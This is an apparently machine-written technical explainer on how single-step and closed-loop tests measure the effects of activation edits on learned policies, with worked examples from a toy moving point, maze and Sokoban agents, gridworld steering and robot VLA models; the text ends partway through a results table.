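# Single-step and closed-loop tests of edits to learned policies: what each shows about cause and effect

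## Measuring an edit at one step and over a whole run

In machine learning, a policy is a learned function that maps an agent's observations, along with any memory it has, to its next action. A policy may move a character through a maze, or turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. A language model that calls software tools is also a policy. The state is the situation a policy faces at a given step, which for a language model includes all the text it has read so far. Each action changes the state, and the changed state becomes the next input. A complete run of this loop, from first step to last, is called a rollout.

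*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop using two kinds of function. One takes the current state, the action and a random draw, and returns the next state. The other takes the state and a random draw, and returns the action. The values of the random draws determine the whole rollout, so an experimenter who changes something inside the policy but keeps the same draws can attribute every later difference to that change.

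Most policies of current interest are neural networks, which compute layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. Researchers can look for patterns in some of these activations to learn what they do, but a pattern may have no influence on the output. To test for influence, researchers overwrite or shift some activations during the computation, keep the trained weights fixed, and see what changes. This intervention is called an activation edit, or edit for short.

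A researcher can measure the effect of an edit in two ways. In a single-step test, the researcher compares the policy's next action with and without the edit on one frozen input. In a closed-loop test, the edit stays in place while the policy acts and its actions bring about new inputs. The two tests estimate different quantities, and their results can differ by a factor of a thousand even in a system as simple as a single point moving along a line.

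### Patching and steering

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe three passes in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, which names the Colosseum instead, and records the output. In the third pass, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the clean prompt. If this restores the answer "Paris", that component matters for producing it.

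The score for a patch is usually a single number computed from a single output, such as the rise in the probability of "Paris", or the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is full recovery. This number depends on choices that look minor. For factual recall in the older language model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a peak in the middle layers that was two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a similar name.

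The method carries over to robots with little change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes images and a text instruction and outputs movements. The network generates a movement through an internal process in which it predicts velocities, and the score is the squared distance between these and the target velocities. Computing this score does not require the robot to move. Each layer and position the researcher checks requires one more pass through the network. These passes add up in a large model but take little computation compared with running a task from start to finish.

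Steering adds, scales or removes a direction in the activations to shift behaviour, without copying activations from a second run. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had language models play repeated two-player games after exchanging messages. They averaged the activations that followed messages about mutual benefit and those that followed self-serving messages, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length one to get a direction v. Adding a multiple of v to an activation vector h shifts it along v, and replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes its component along v.

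### Four tests on one moving point

Suppose a network computes its action as a weighted sum of its last layer's activations. Steering that adds a constant vector to this layer then raises the action by the same amount, d, for every input.

Suppose this policy controls a point on a line. The position is x, the action is u, and the next position is x + u. Without the edit, u = −kx. A positive k pushes the point back towards zero, and a negative k pushes it further away. If k = 0, the action doesn't depend on the position. With the edit, u = −kx + d. The point starts at x = 0, so in the unedited rollout every action is zero and the point never moves. Any displacement in the edited rollout is therefore the effect of the edit.

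A researcher can test the edit in four ways, and each holds something different fixed.

A **single-step test** gives the edited and unedited policies the same state once and compares their outputs. Here the difference is (−kx + d) − (−kx) = d for every x and k, because the −kx terms cancel.

A **fixed-history test**, which many papers call open-loop, repeats the comparison at each step of a recorded rollout while keeping the recorded states fixed. Lorè and colleagues did this with recorded games. They changed the current message and recomputed the probabilities of the next move, but didn't let the new move alter the rest of the game. In the example of the line, a fixed-history test over 50 steps gives d at every step. Adding these results to forecast the displacement gives 50d, again for every k.

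In a **one-time edit followed by a free run**, the researcher applies the edit at one step and then lets the system continue without it. The first action moves the point to d, and every later step multiplies the position by 1 − k. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this design to language-model agents. It changes one action, observation or piece of history, and the agent recomputes everything after that point. Because a language model samples its words at random, one change produces a distribution of outcomes. *RolloutFaith* (2026) does something similar with visual world models, which are networks that predict the next image from the current one and an action. It uses the same actions in the edited and comparison branches, so a difference can last only through the model's own predictions.

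A **sustained closed-loop test** keeps the edit in place at every step and compares the whole rollout with an unedited one. Lorè and colleagues did this too: they removed the direction v at every choice of action while the models played new games. (The similar-sounding "closed-loop steering" in some papers means an edit whose strength changes during the run in response to behaviour, which is a kind of edit and not a kind of test.)

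For the sustained edit, write m = 1 − k. Each step turns x into mx + d, so the positions run d, then md + d, then m²d + md + d, and after T steps

x(T) = d(1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1)).

Multiplying both sides by m and subtracting cancels all but two terms on the right, which leaves (1 − m)x(T) = d(1 − m^T), or

x(T) = d(1 − m^T)/(1 − m).

When m = 1, the formula divides by zero, but the sum is T copies of d, so x(T) = Td. Take T = 50. With k = 0.5, m is 0.5 and m^50 is negligible, so the displacement is about 2d. With k = 0, it is 50d. With k = −0.1, m is 1.1 and 1.1^50 is about 117.4, so the displacement is 116.4d/0.1, or about 1,164d.

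| Test | What the researcher holds fixed | Outcome | k = 0.5 | k = 0 | k = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | The state | Change in one action | d | d | d |
| Fixed-history | All 50 recorded states | Change in action at each step | d | d | d |
| One-time edit, free run | The start; the edit is on for one step | Displacement after 50 steps | about 0 | d | about 107d |
| Sustained closed-loop | The start; the edit is on throughout | Displacement after 50 steps | about 2d | 50d | about 1,164d |

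The tests on fixed states correctly show that the edit adds d to the action every time. But their result doesn't depend on k, which determines where the point ends up, so repeating them on more recorded states would not help predict that. The forecast of 50d from the fixed history is right only when the policy ignores the point's position. It is 25 times too large for k = 0.5 and about 23 times too small for k = −0.1. Finding where actual robot tasks fall between these cases would require measurement.

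### Direct, state-carried and total effects

Epidemiologists faced the same problem earlier. Smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure and partly in other ways, and a trial comparing smokers with non-smokers measures the combined effect. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied when the direct and indirect effects can be separated. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, restated Robins and Greenland's "pure direct effect", which is the effect smoking would have had if blood pressure had stayed where it would have been without smoking. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, adopted this definition and called it the "natural direct effect".

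For a policy, the edit corresponds to smoking and the later states correspond to blood pressure. The definitions need only three outcomes: A, from the unedited rollout; B, from the edited policy when it receives the states of the unedited rollout; and C, from the edited rollout, where the policy receives the states its own actions lead to.

- The **total effect** is C − A, the whole difference between the edited and unedited rollouts.
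- The **direct effect** is B − A, the part that remains when the later states keep their unedited values.
- The **state-carried effect** is C − B, the part that arises because the edit changed later states. It equals the total effect minus the direct effect.

For the point on the line, the outcome is its final position. B is the outcome when the edited policy receives a reading of zero at every step, as in the unedited rollout, while the point itself moves. Fifty actions of size d carry the point to 50d, so the direct effect is 50d for every k. The state-carried effect is about −48d for the corrective policy (k = 0.5), because feedback cancels nearly all of the direct effect. It is zero for k = 0 and about +1,114d for k = −0.1.

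Opposite signs of this kind also occur outside toy systems. Pearl uses an example from an older philosophical discussion, in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's protective indirect effect can therefore mask its harmful direct effect.

The definitions depend on what the researcher holds fixed. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) considers changing one step of an agent's run while holding the later actions, rather than the states, at their original values. For a one-time edit on the line, this gives one action of d followed by 49 actions of zero, so the direct effect is d. Pearl also distinguishes the natural direct effect from the "controlled" direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the level of the intermediate variable. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*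 (2020) notes that each level has its own controlled direct effect.

If the state-carried effect is defined separately, by giving the unedited policy the states of the edited rollout, the direct and state-carried effects may not add up to the total. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the effect carried by the aspirin is zero too. Yet ordinary treatment cures him, because he then gets both. Subtracting the direct effect from the total counts this combined effect as part of the state-carried effect. In linear systems such as the moving point, there is no combined effect, so the order in which the policy and the states are changed makes no difference.

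Triantafyllou and colleagues encountered this in sequential decisions, where they split the effect of changing one action into a part that travels through later actions and a part that travels through changes of state. They showed with a counterexample that the two parts do not always add up to the total effect. Their theorem accounts for the total by measuring one of the parts in reverse, from the changed action back to the original. In a simulated sepsis case, overriding an AI system's recommendation at step 10 would have raised the chance of successful treatment from zero to 82%. About 46% of that effect went through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and about 54% through the patient's condition.

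Direct and indirect effects are easier to separate in policies than in patients, because a policy's run can often be restarted from an earlier state. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate these effects without special assumptions, even in a trial where each person receives both treatments in turn. To observe the direct effect, one would have to withhold the exposure, record the intermediate variable, "return each subject to their pre-intervention state" (the earlier paper's words, quoted by Robins and Richardson), and start again. This is impossible with people, but it can be done in a simulator or with a language model whose transcript has been saved. A physical robot can be reset only roughly, since nobody puts every object back in exactly the same place.

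Even when a direct effect can be measured, it may apply to an odd situation. An edited policy that reads its position on the line as zero when it is really at 30d has a broken sensor. Mahale quantifies the oddness in an artificial four-step chain, where a late step copies an earlier one with probability 0.9. After the earlier step changes, the policy would take the original late action only one time in ten. When this probability is small, he therefore advises treating the remainder (total effect minus direct effect) as bounded rather than precisely estimated.

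### The same random draws in both runs

Most policies and many environments are partly random, so two rollouts differ even without an edit. Experimenters usually address this with common random numbers, which means using the same random draws in the edited and unedited runs. In practice, they give both runs the same random seed and starting state.

Suppose each step on the line also adds a random push with standard deviation σ, that k = 0.5, and that d is 0.1σ. The edit displaces the point by 0.2σ. If the two runs have independent pushes, the difference between their final positions has a standard deviation of about 1.6σ, and roughly 270 pairs of rollouts are needed for the effect to be twice its standard error. If both runs receive the same pushes, the pushes cancel and one pair gives exactly 0.2σ. Few real systems are linear, so the cancellation is rarely exact, and Mahale constructs cases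 where shared draws make the measured effect of a decisive step exactly zero. Sharing draws is still a standard way to keep ordinary noise out of the comparison. Lorè and colleagues, for example, paired each game played with the direction removed with a clean game that had the same context and seed.

### State divergence

The state divergence is the distance between the states of the edited and unedited runs at the same step. On the line, it is the absolute value of x. Working through the case k = 0.5 step by step shows how this measure can be misleading.

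The edited policy's first action is d, which moves the point to d. There the policy's own correction is −0.5d and the edit adds d again, so the second action is 0.5d. Each later action is half the one before, and the eleventh is already below a thousandth of d. The point's position approaches 2d. In the unedited run every action is zero, so a researcher who compares the fiftieth action of the two runs finds almost no difference and may conclude that the edit did nothing or wore off, even though the point is still 2d from where it would have been. Averaging the actions over the whole run helps little, because the mean difference is only 0.04d.

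The edit still adds d to the action late in the run. At x = 2d the unedited policy would output −d, so the edited policy outputs zero. The late comparison compares an edited policy at 2d with an unedited policy at 0, so it mixes the effects of two changes, one in the network and one in its input. Here those effects cancel. With k = −0.1 they reinforce each other instead, and the fiftieth actions differ by about 107d, of which the edit itself contributes d.

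A closed-loop test is meant to capture state divergence, but that divergence also means the test's later steps no longer compare the two policies in the same state. A researcher can restore the like-for-like comparison by giving the unedited policy the state x = 2d too, and will measure d again. But this is another single-step test at a new state, and its result leaves out the effect of the displacement. On the line, the result is the same whichever state the two policies share. In a neural network, the choice of state may matter a great deal, because the same added vector can have a strong effect on one input and none on another, and some inputs occur only in the edited run.

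Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, made both kinds of measurement on one robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in 30 simulated manipulation tasks. They changed inputs rather than activations, but the measurement question is the same. For one stretch of a task, they replaced a camera image, the arm's readings of its own position, or the instruction. They ranked the inputs once by how much the immediate action changed, and once by how much task success fell when the policy ran on from the altered situation, with new observations at each step. They then replaced the top one to five items in each ranking and scored the loss of success, with a higher score meaning that the ranking had found inputs the task needed. The closed-loop ranking scored 0.81, the immediate-action ranking 0.67, and a random ranking 0.28. The comparison was not neutral, because closed-loop success was used both to produce the winning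 ranking and to score all three. Still, the results show that a large change in the next action is an imperfect guide to what a task depends on.

Kim and Park measured divergence by comparing the position of the robot's gripper in the original and altered runs at the same control step. They did not stretch time to line the paths up, so an arm that follows the same path a little late counts as displaced. If the altered run ended early, they used the gripper's last position for the remaining steps of the original run.

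They also measured the arm's path separately from whether the task succeeded. Some pairs of inputs, one early in the task and one late, seemed able to substitute for each other. When the researchers removed the early input in such a pair, the average distance between the new path and the original grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres over the task. But in 62.5% of these cases, averaged over tasks, the later input helped to rescue the task without returning the arm to its original path. A closed-loop test scored only by success would miss that displacement, much as a comparison of late actions misses that the point is at 2d.

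## Edits to agents in small mazes and gridworlds

The fixed-state tests of the moving point did not reveal k because they recorded only the edit's change to each action. A researcher who recorded the edited policy's full output at every position would have −kx + d and could calculate the rollout without running it. So single-step measurements determine the closed-loop result if the policy has no memory, the researcher knows how the environment responds to each action, and the researcher measures the edited policy in every state an edited run could reach.

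Let p_t(s) be the probability that the edited run is in state s at step t. Let π_e(a|s) be the edited policy's probability of taking action a there, and P(s′|s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′. Then

p_(t+1)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a p_t(s) π_e(a|s) P(s′|s, a).

Repeating this calculation from a known first state gives the probability of every state at every later step. In most systems the hard part is measuring π_e in every state, which is easy in a small maze.

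### A maze network measured at every square

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and when it is elsewhere, the policy sometimes ignores it and heads for that corner. The network's input at each step is one image of the maze, so within a given maze only the agent's position changes. The researchers ran the network once at every open square, with and without an edit, and drew an arrow at each square to show which direction the action probabilities favoured. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, this takes at most 625 passes for each version of the policy.

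For one edit, they recorded activations about halfway through the network with the agent at the start square, once with the cheese present and once without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this fixed vector at every square. In some mazes the resulting map matched the map of the unedited policy with the cheese hidden, though in at least one maze it did not. If two maps agree at every square, the rollouts must follow the same probabilities too, at least until the agent happens to reach the cheese and the run ends, so the maps support a conclusion about whole runs.

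Each result applies only to the edit that the researchers measured. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the policy much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the point where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Adding the same vector had no effect on that probability.

Mini and colleagues also tried to draw the agent to squares of their choice by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. They scored the edit by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to the target (the nth root of their product, for a path of n steps). In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all targets. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels (grids of activations) that track the cheese.

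This score is not the chance of reaching the target. Suppose a policy in a corridor of 20 steps moves forward with probability 0.695 and otherwise moves back, or stays put at the closed end where it starts. It walks the corridor without a mistake only about seven times in 10,000, but it still reaches the far end eventually, after about 49 steps on average. In a maze with side branches, a wrong step can lead somewhere the policy doesn't come back from. Both cases can be worked out from the map of action probabilities by using the equation above, but not by averaging the map.

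Averages over squares can hide an edit's effect in another way. Mini and colleagues replaced the eleven channels' activations with activations from a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Over all open squares of 30 mazes, using activations from a random maze changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26%, against 0.88% for a maze with matching cheese. The two sets of percentages measure different things and are not directly comparable. But most squares in a maze offer little choice, and the researchers note that their average cannot distinguish many tiny changes from a few at pivotal squares.

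### A Sokoban agent with memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network, so it keeps activations from one step to the next. Its memory, called the cell state, has 32 values for every square of the board in each of three layers, or 6,144 in total. The agent can act differently on the same board when these values differ. No one can list every combination of board and memory, so a map like the one for the maze network is impossible.

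The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the 32 values at each square. Some probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and others predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. "Never" was also a possible answer. A probe has a vector w for each answer, and the edit adds w to the cell state at a chosen square.

The researchers tested these edits on levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long route. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, but only until the agent or the box had made the corresponding move. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are not independent.

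| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The figures are success rates, with standard deviations over five probes. The random vectors were similar in length to the trained ones, and their results for the agent's route vary so much that some must have worked often and others rarely. This isn't very surprising with only two routes, because anything that steers the agent away from one may send it down the other. The box results in layer 3 are harder to explain this way, because random vectors almost never succeeded there.

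An edit applied at every step is harder to interpret when the agent has memory. Suppose a memory value kept 90% of its size from each step to the next, and a researcher added w every time. The total would build up towards 10w, while a single-step test on a fresh memory would measure the effect of w alone. A real recurrent network learns how much to keep, and the amount varies with the input, so the build-up could be larger or smaller. Bush and colleagues found that success fell when they scaled the vectors too low or too high.

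A fixed-history test of an agent with memory also requires a choice that does not arise for the maze network. The researcher shows the agent the recorded boards and either resets its memory to the recorded values each time or lets the edited memory carry forward. Only the second version includes the edit's effects through memory.

In a further set of 200 levels, the researchers applied the edit for only part of each run. Without the edit, the agent solved none of these levels because it pushed the nearest box into the mouth of a corridor and blocked its own way. The researchers edited the cell state until the agent had moved this box, then stopped, and the agent went on to solve many of the levels. The effect outlasted the edit, but success alone doesn't show whether this was due to the changed memory or the box's new position. Giving the agent its unedited memory together with the new board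 would distinguish these explanations.

### The performance-difference identity

For any two policies in the same environment, the performance-difference identity is an exact formula connecting single-step changes to the change in the outcome of a whole run. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) among the first papers to state it.

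Call the unedited policy the base policy, and let the return be the total number of points scored in a rollout. V_t(s) is the average number of points still to come if the base policy acts from state s at step t onwards. Q_t(s, a) is the same average if the next action is a and the base policy takes over after that. The advantage of the action is the difference, A_t(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s). The identity is then

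average edited return − average base return = Σ_t E[A_t(s_t, a_t)],

where E is an average over the states s_t and actions a_t of the edited policy's rollouts.

To prove this, let r_t be the points scored at step t of an edited rollout, and sum r_t + V_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − V_t(s_t) over all steps. The V terms cancel except for the first and last, and the last is zero because no points remain after the final step. The sum is therefore the edited return minus V_0(s_0), the base policy's average score from the same start. For a given state and action, the average of each term is the advantage.

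The advantages are the base policy's, taken at the states that the edited policy visits. To see why this matters, suppose the base policy starts at S, always goes to A, and always succeeds, which earns 100 points. It never visits another state, B, but it would succeed from there too. An edit sends the policy to B 10% of the time and makes it always fail there. The base policy averages 100 points and the edited policy averages 90.

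Suppose a researcher scores the edit only in the states that the base policy visits, S and A, and assumes that the base policy acts afterwards. Going from S to B does not lower the expected return, because the base policy would succeed from B. At A the edit changes nothing. The edit therefore scores zero, but in rollouts the edited policy loses 10 points on average. The identity accounts for this loss, because the edited policy visits B in a tenth of its runs and its action there has an advantage of −100.

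The researcher could also keep the base policy's states but assume that the edited policy acts afterwards. A version of the formula in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) does this. It weights states by one policy's visits and uses the other policy's values. Under this assumption, going from S to B reduces the score from 100 points to zero. The edit causes this move 10% of the time, which again gives −10.

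| States in which the researcher scores the edit | Base policy acts afterwards | Edited policy acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Those the base policy visits | 0 | −10 |
| Those the edited policy visits | −10 | −20 |

In the last cell, the researcher counts the same loss twice, once at S for going to B and again at B for failing there. Both correct entries require information from edited runs, either about where the runs go or about how they end.

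*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a 2023 monograph, notes that the identity can be used to assign credit to individual actions. Running the edited policy already gives the total, so the identity adds only the division of that total among steps. But this division is not unique. For the same edit, one correct version of the identity assigns the whole loss to B and the other assigns it to S.

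For the Sokoban agent, the "state" in the formula has to include the network's memory, and the "action" has to include what the network writes to it. Otherwise, an edit that only changes what the network stores for later would appear to have no effect at the step where it was applied.

Kakade and Langford also worked out when it is safe to use the base policy's states as a shortcut. They considered a mixed policy that, in each state, follows the changed policy with probability α and the base policy otherwise. For small α, the score on the base policy's states matches the change in return to first order, with an error proportional to α². In the example, the mixed policy goes to B with probability 0.1α and fails there with probability α, so it loses 10α² points, which is 0.1 points for α = 0.1 and the full 10 points for α = 1.

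They also proved that, for larger α, the change in return is at least the first-order estimate minus a penalty. The penalty depends on the largest average advantage or disadvantage of the changed policy in any state. In the example, this largest value occurs in state B, which the base policy never visits, so a researcher who tests only on recorded runs could not calculate the penalty. Scaling down an activation edit also differs from mixing two policies, because a network's output can jump when an activation crosses some threshold.

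### Two routes from one fork

The states that follow a choice can also mislead a researcher who is still looking for an edit. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained small, memoryless networks to go from a start square to a goal by either an upper or a lower route, each four moves long. The networks took the upper route 43% of the time. The researchers then tried to steer them toward one route.

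A common recipe, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the difference between two average activations, much as Lorè and colleagues did, but here the averages come from runs along the desired route and runs along the other. The researchers compared it with two other methods that also learn from labelled activations. COAST, developed for robot policies, rescales activations towards patterns found in desired runs and away from those in undesired runs. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart and follows its gradient. These are the results when the researchers fitted each method to 20 rollouts:

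| Method | Upper-route probability when steering up | Lower-route probability when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| CAA | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| COAST | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |
| Policy-gradient steering | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |

CAA and K-Steer stayed within the spread of the unedited networks. COAST moved both probabilities towards one half, which was not the intended effect in the downward case.

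A network without memory computes its activations from the current observation alone. At the start square, where the routes fork, that observation is the same whichever way the run later goes. The activation vector h is therefore also the same, and the contrast between the two routes is h − h = 0. Runs differ at this point only because the network samples its action from its probabilities, so no activation recorded before the choice could explain why one run went up and another went down.

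CAA still produces a nonzero vector, because it averages over whole runs. With one four-move run along each route, each average contains h with weight one quarter, so h cancels, leaving the difference between the activations at the three later squares of each route. This vector describes where the agent is after it has chosen. Adding it at the fork makes the activations more like those on the upper route, but the policy's actions there are right, right and down, and don't include the move up that the agent needs to enter that route.

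Policy-gradient steering uses the same runs but starts from the actions. For each step, it calculates how the activations would have to change to make the chosen action more likely, then multiplies this by the later return minus a typical return. The steering vector is the average over steps of (G − b)∇_h log π(a|o), where G is the later return, b the typical return, h the activations, and π(a|o) the probability of action a given observation o.

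This can be worked out by hand at the last hidden layer. Let w_a be the weights that turn the activations into the score for action a, and w̄ the average of these weights over actions, weighted by the actions' probabilities. The gradient for a chosen action a is w_a − w̄. If an upper-route run has return +1 and a lower-route run has return −1, their contributions at the fork sum to (w_up − w̄) − (w_down − w̄) = w_up − w_down. The contributions don't cancel, even though the activations were identical, because the runs took different actions.

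The later steps matter less because the policy is nearly certain of them, which makes w_a close to w̄. In the published action probabilities, for example, the unedited policy moves down 93% of the time at the last square of the upper route. The final steps of the two routes pull in the wrong direction, towards down and away from up, but only about a sixth as strongly as the fork pulls in the correct direction.

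Poupart and colleagues published the action probabilities at every square before and after the edit, so this gridworld meets the conditions for predicting rollouts from single steps. At the start square, the edit raises the probability of moving up from 0.42 to 0.73 and lowers the probability of moving down from 0.54 to 0.19. If a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, applying the equation for p_t to all the squares gives an upper-route probability of 0.44 without the edit and 0.80 with it. The reported values are 0.43 and 0.82. The predicted path lengths, 4.33 and 4.59 moves, are also within the reported spreads.

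The map also shows an unwanted effect at the upper route's last square. The agent needs to go down there, but the edit raises the probability of moving up, which is useless, from 0.05 to 0.19. The edit applies the same vector everywhere, so it also favours "up" in places where the researchers didn't want it to.

CAA failed here because it did not find the right edit. A single-step test at the fork would have shown this, since the vector barely changes the choice there. A difference between successful and unsuccessful runs can be mistaken for the cause of success when the runs were already in different states by the time it appeared. Agents with memory are a partial exception, because two of them can have different activations for the same observation. Even then, a contrast averaged over whole runs mixes what came before the choice with what followed it.

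The same researchers also tested edits in simulated football, where they set every method to change the action probabilities by about the same average amount. The original team completed 6.0 ± 4.6 passes per match. Policy-gradient steering raised this to 29.8 ± 16.0, while a random vector gave 5.6 ± 6.6 and fine-tuning gave 4.8 ± 6.5. The spreads are wide, but edits of nearly equal average size at each step led to very different numbers of passes over a match.

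## Robot models patched at the first timestep, then tested on whole tasks

Mini and colleagues could run their maze network at every open square, but a robot's cameras can produce too many different images to check them all. A researcher who patches a robot policy therefore has to pick a few states and then test whether the results hold elsewhere. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) patched three robot policies at the first moment of a task and mapped the layers where a patch redirected the arm. They then used the map to build policies with most of their internal connections removed, and these completed whole tasks about as often as unrestricted ones. The whole-task tests do not directly confirm the single-step results in closed loop, because the two experiments edit different things.

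### From images and instructions to movements

The three policies, MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5, are all VLAs with two main parts. The backbone is a large network that its developers first trained on images and text. It turns the camera images and the instruction into activations at a series of positions, one for each image patch and each word or word fragment. Each layer then updates these activations. The action expert is a smaller network that turns the backbone's activations into movements.

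*MolmoB0T* (2026) introduced MolmoBot, in which each layer of the action expert receives activations from the matching layer of the backbone. Both parts have 36 layers, so there are 36 connections between them, compared with 18 in π0.5.

The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes (ten in MolmoBot) into an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. MolmoBot predicts 16 movements, carries out the first eight and then takes new images. At 15 movements per second, the arm moves for about half a second between sets of images. A single-step test of such a policy therefore yields a path of about a second, but nothing that happens along the way can change that path.

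### Exchanging the apple and the banana

Swann and colleagues placed 13 pairs of household objects in front of a robot arm and recorded each pair in two layouts, with left and right swapped. They combined each layout with a request for each object, which gave 52 inputs. The arm always started in the same position.

Suppose the original input shows an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. A patch from another input, the donor, might transfer the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location of the target. The researchers used three kinds of donor to tell these apart. The table shows which side the arm should reach toward if the patch transfers only one of these.

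| Donor input | Layout only | Requested object only | Target location only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects exchanged, asks for the banana | right | right | left |
| B: same scene, asks for the banana | left | right | right |
| C: objects exchanged, asks for the apple | right | left | right |

In comparison A, the target is on the left in both inputs, so transferring its location changes nothing. Transferring "banana" sends the arm to the right because the banana is on the right in the original scene.

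To score a patch, the researchers calculated the path of the gripper from the predicted movements. Let o be the original path, p the path after the patch, and r the path that leads to the other object in the original scene. The normalised trajectory shift, E, measures how far the patch moves the path from o towards r. For a single patch, it can be written as

E = (p − o)·(r − o) / |r − o|².

E is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it redirects the arm completely. For example, using only the endpoints of the paths, suppose the original ends 10 cm left of centre, at (−10, 0), and the reference ends at (10, 0). A patched path that ends at (6, 5) has moved by (16, 5), so E = (16 × 20 + 5 × 0)/20² = 0.8. The 5 cm of movement away from the line between the two objects does not affect E, so the researchers also measured displacement in all directions, and the same layers stood out.

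The researchers used the same starting random numbers for the runs they compared, and repeated each patch with eight different draws. Patching 26 pairs of inputs in both directions, with eight draws each, gave 416 patches for every setting in every comparison.

They patched each connection between the backbone and the action expert individually, and each group of three neighbouring connections. The three models have 90 connections and 84 such groups in total, which makes 174 settings. Testing all of them in comparisons B and C took 2 × 174 × 416 = 144,768 patches, out of more than 775,000 in the whole study.

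In every model, the effect was concentrated in one to three connections in the middle-to-late layers. These were in layers 23 to 25 in MolmoBot, counting from zero, and layers 14 to 16 in π0.5. In MolmoAct2, which also has 36 layers, patches at the last text position before the action had their largest effect around layers 22 and 23.

In comparison A, E stayed within 0.022 of zero at every connection and group of three. This fits the idea that the connections carry the target's location, but it also fits the idea that they carry both the requested object and the layout. Each patch replaces the activations at all positions, so it would transfer both, and the banana in the exchanged layout is on the left, where the apple was originally. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers patched only the image positions, only the noun or only the text, inside the backbone at the same layers.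 With these patches, E stayed within 0.05 of zero in comparison A but reached between 0.42 and 0.88 in B and C.

Patches in earlier layers show that the image positions there carry the layout and the noun carries the object's identity. The backbone combines the two into a location in later layers. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 hold this location at text positions. π0.5 also holds it at image positions, because its design lets those positions use information from the instruction.

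When Swann and colleagues patched all but the strongest connection, or all but the strongest three, the effect fell substantially but remained appreciable. The other connections therefore carry some usable information even at the first timestep.

### Whole tasks with most connections removed

The researchers then built a version of MolmoBot whose action expert receives activations only from layers 23 to 25. They tested it on 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 each of picking up an object, placing one object in or on another, and placing one object next to another. Every policy ran on the same episodes with the same noise seeds. The restricted policy succeeded in 46.7% of episodes and the policy with all 36 connections in 46.9%, a difference of about six episodes. The restriction also cut the computation per action chunk by a third, partly because the backbone can stop after layer 25. A policy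 that kept only the connection from layer 24, which the researchers adapted from the released model, succeeded in 44.5%.

They also ran two versions of π0.5 on a real robot, one with all 18 connections and one with only layers 14 to 16. The times are medians over successful trials.

| Task | Trials per policy | Successes, all layers | Successes, layers 14–16 | Time, all layers | Time, layers 14–16 |
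|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in basket | 25 | 22 | 22 | 53.6 s | 45.4 s |
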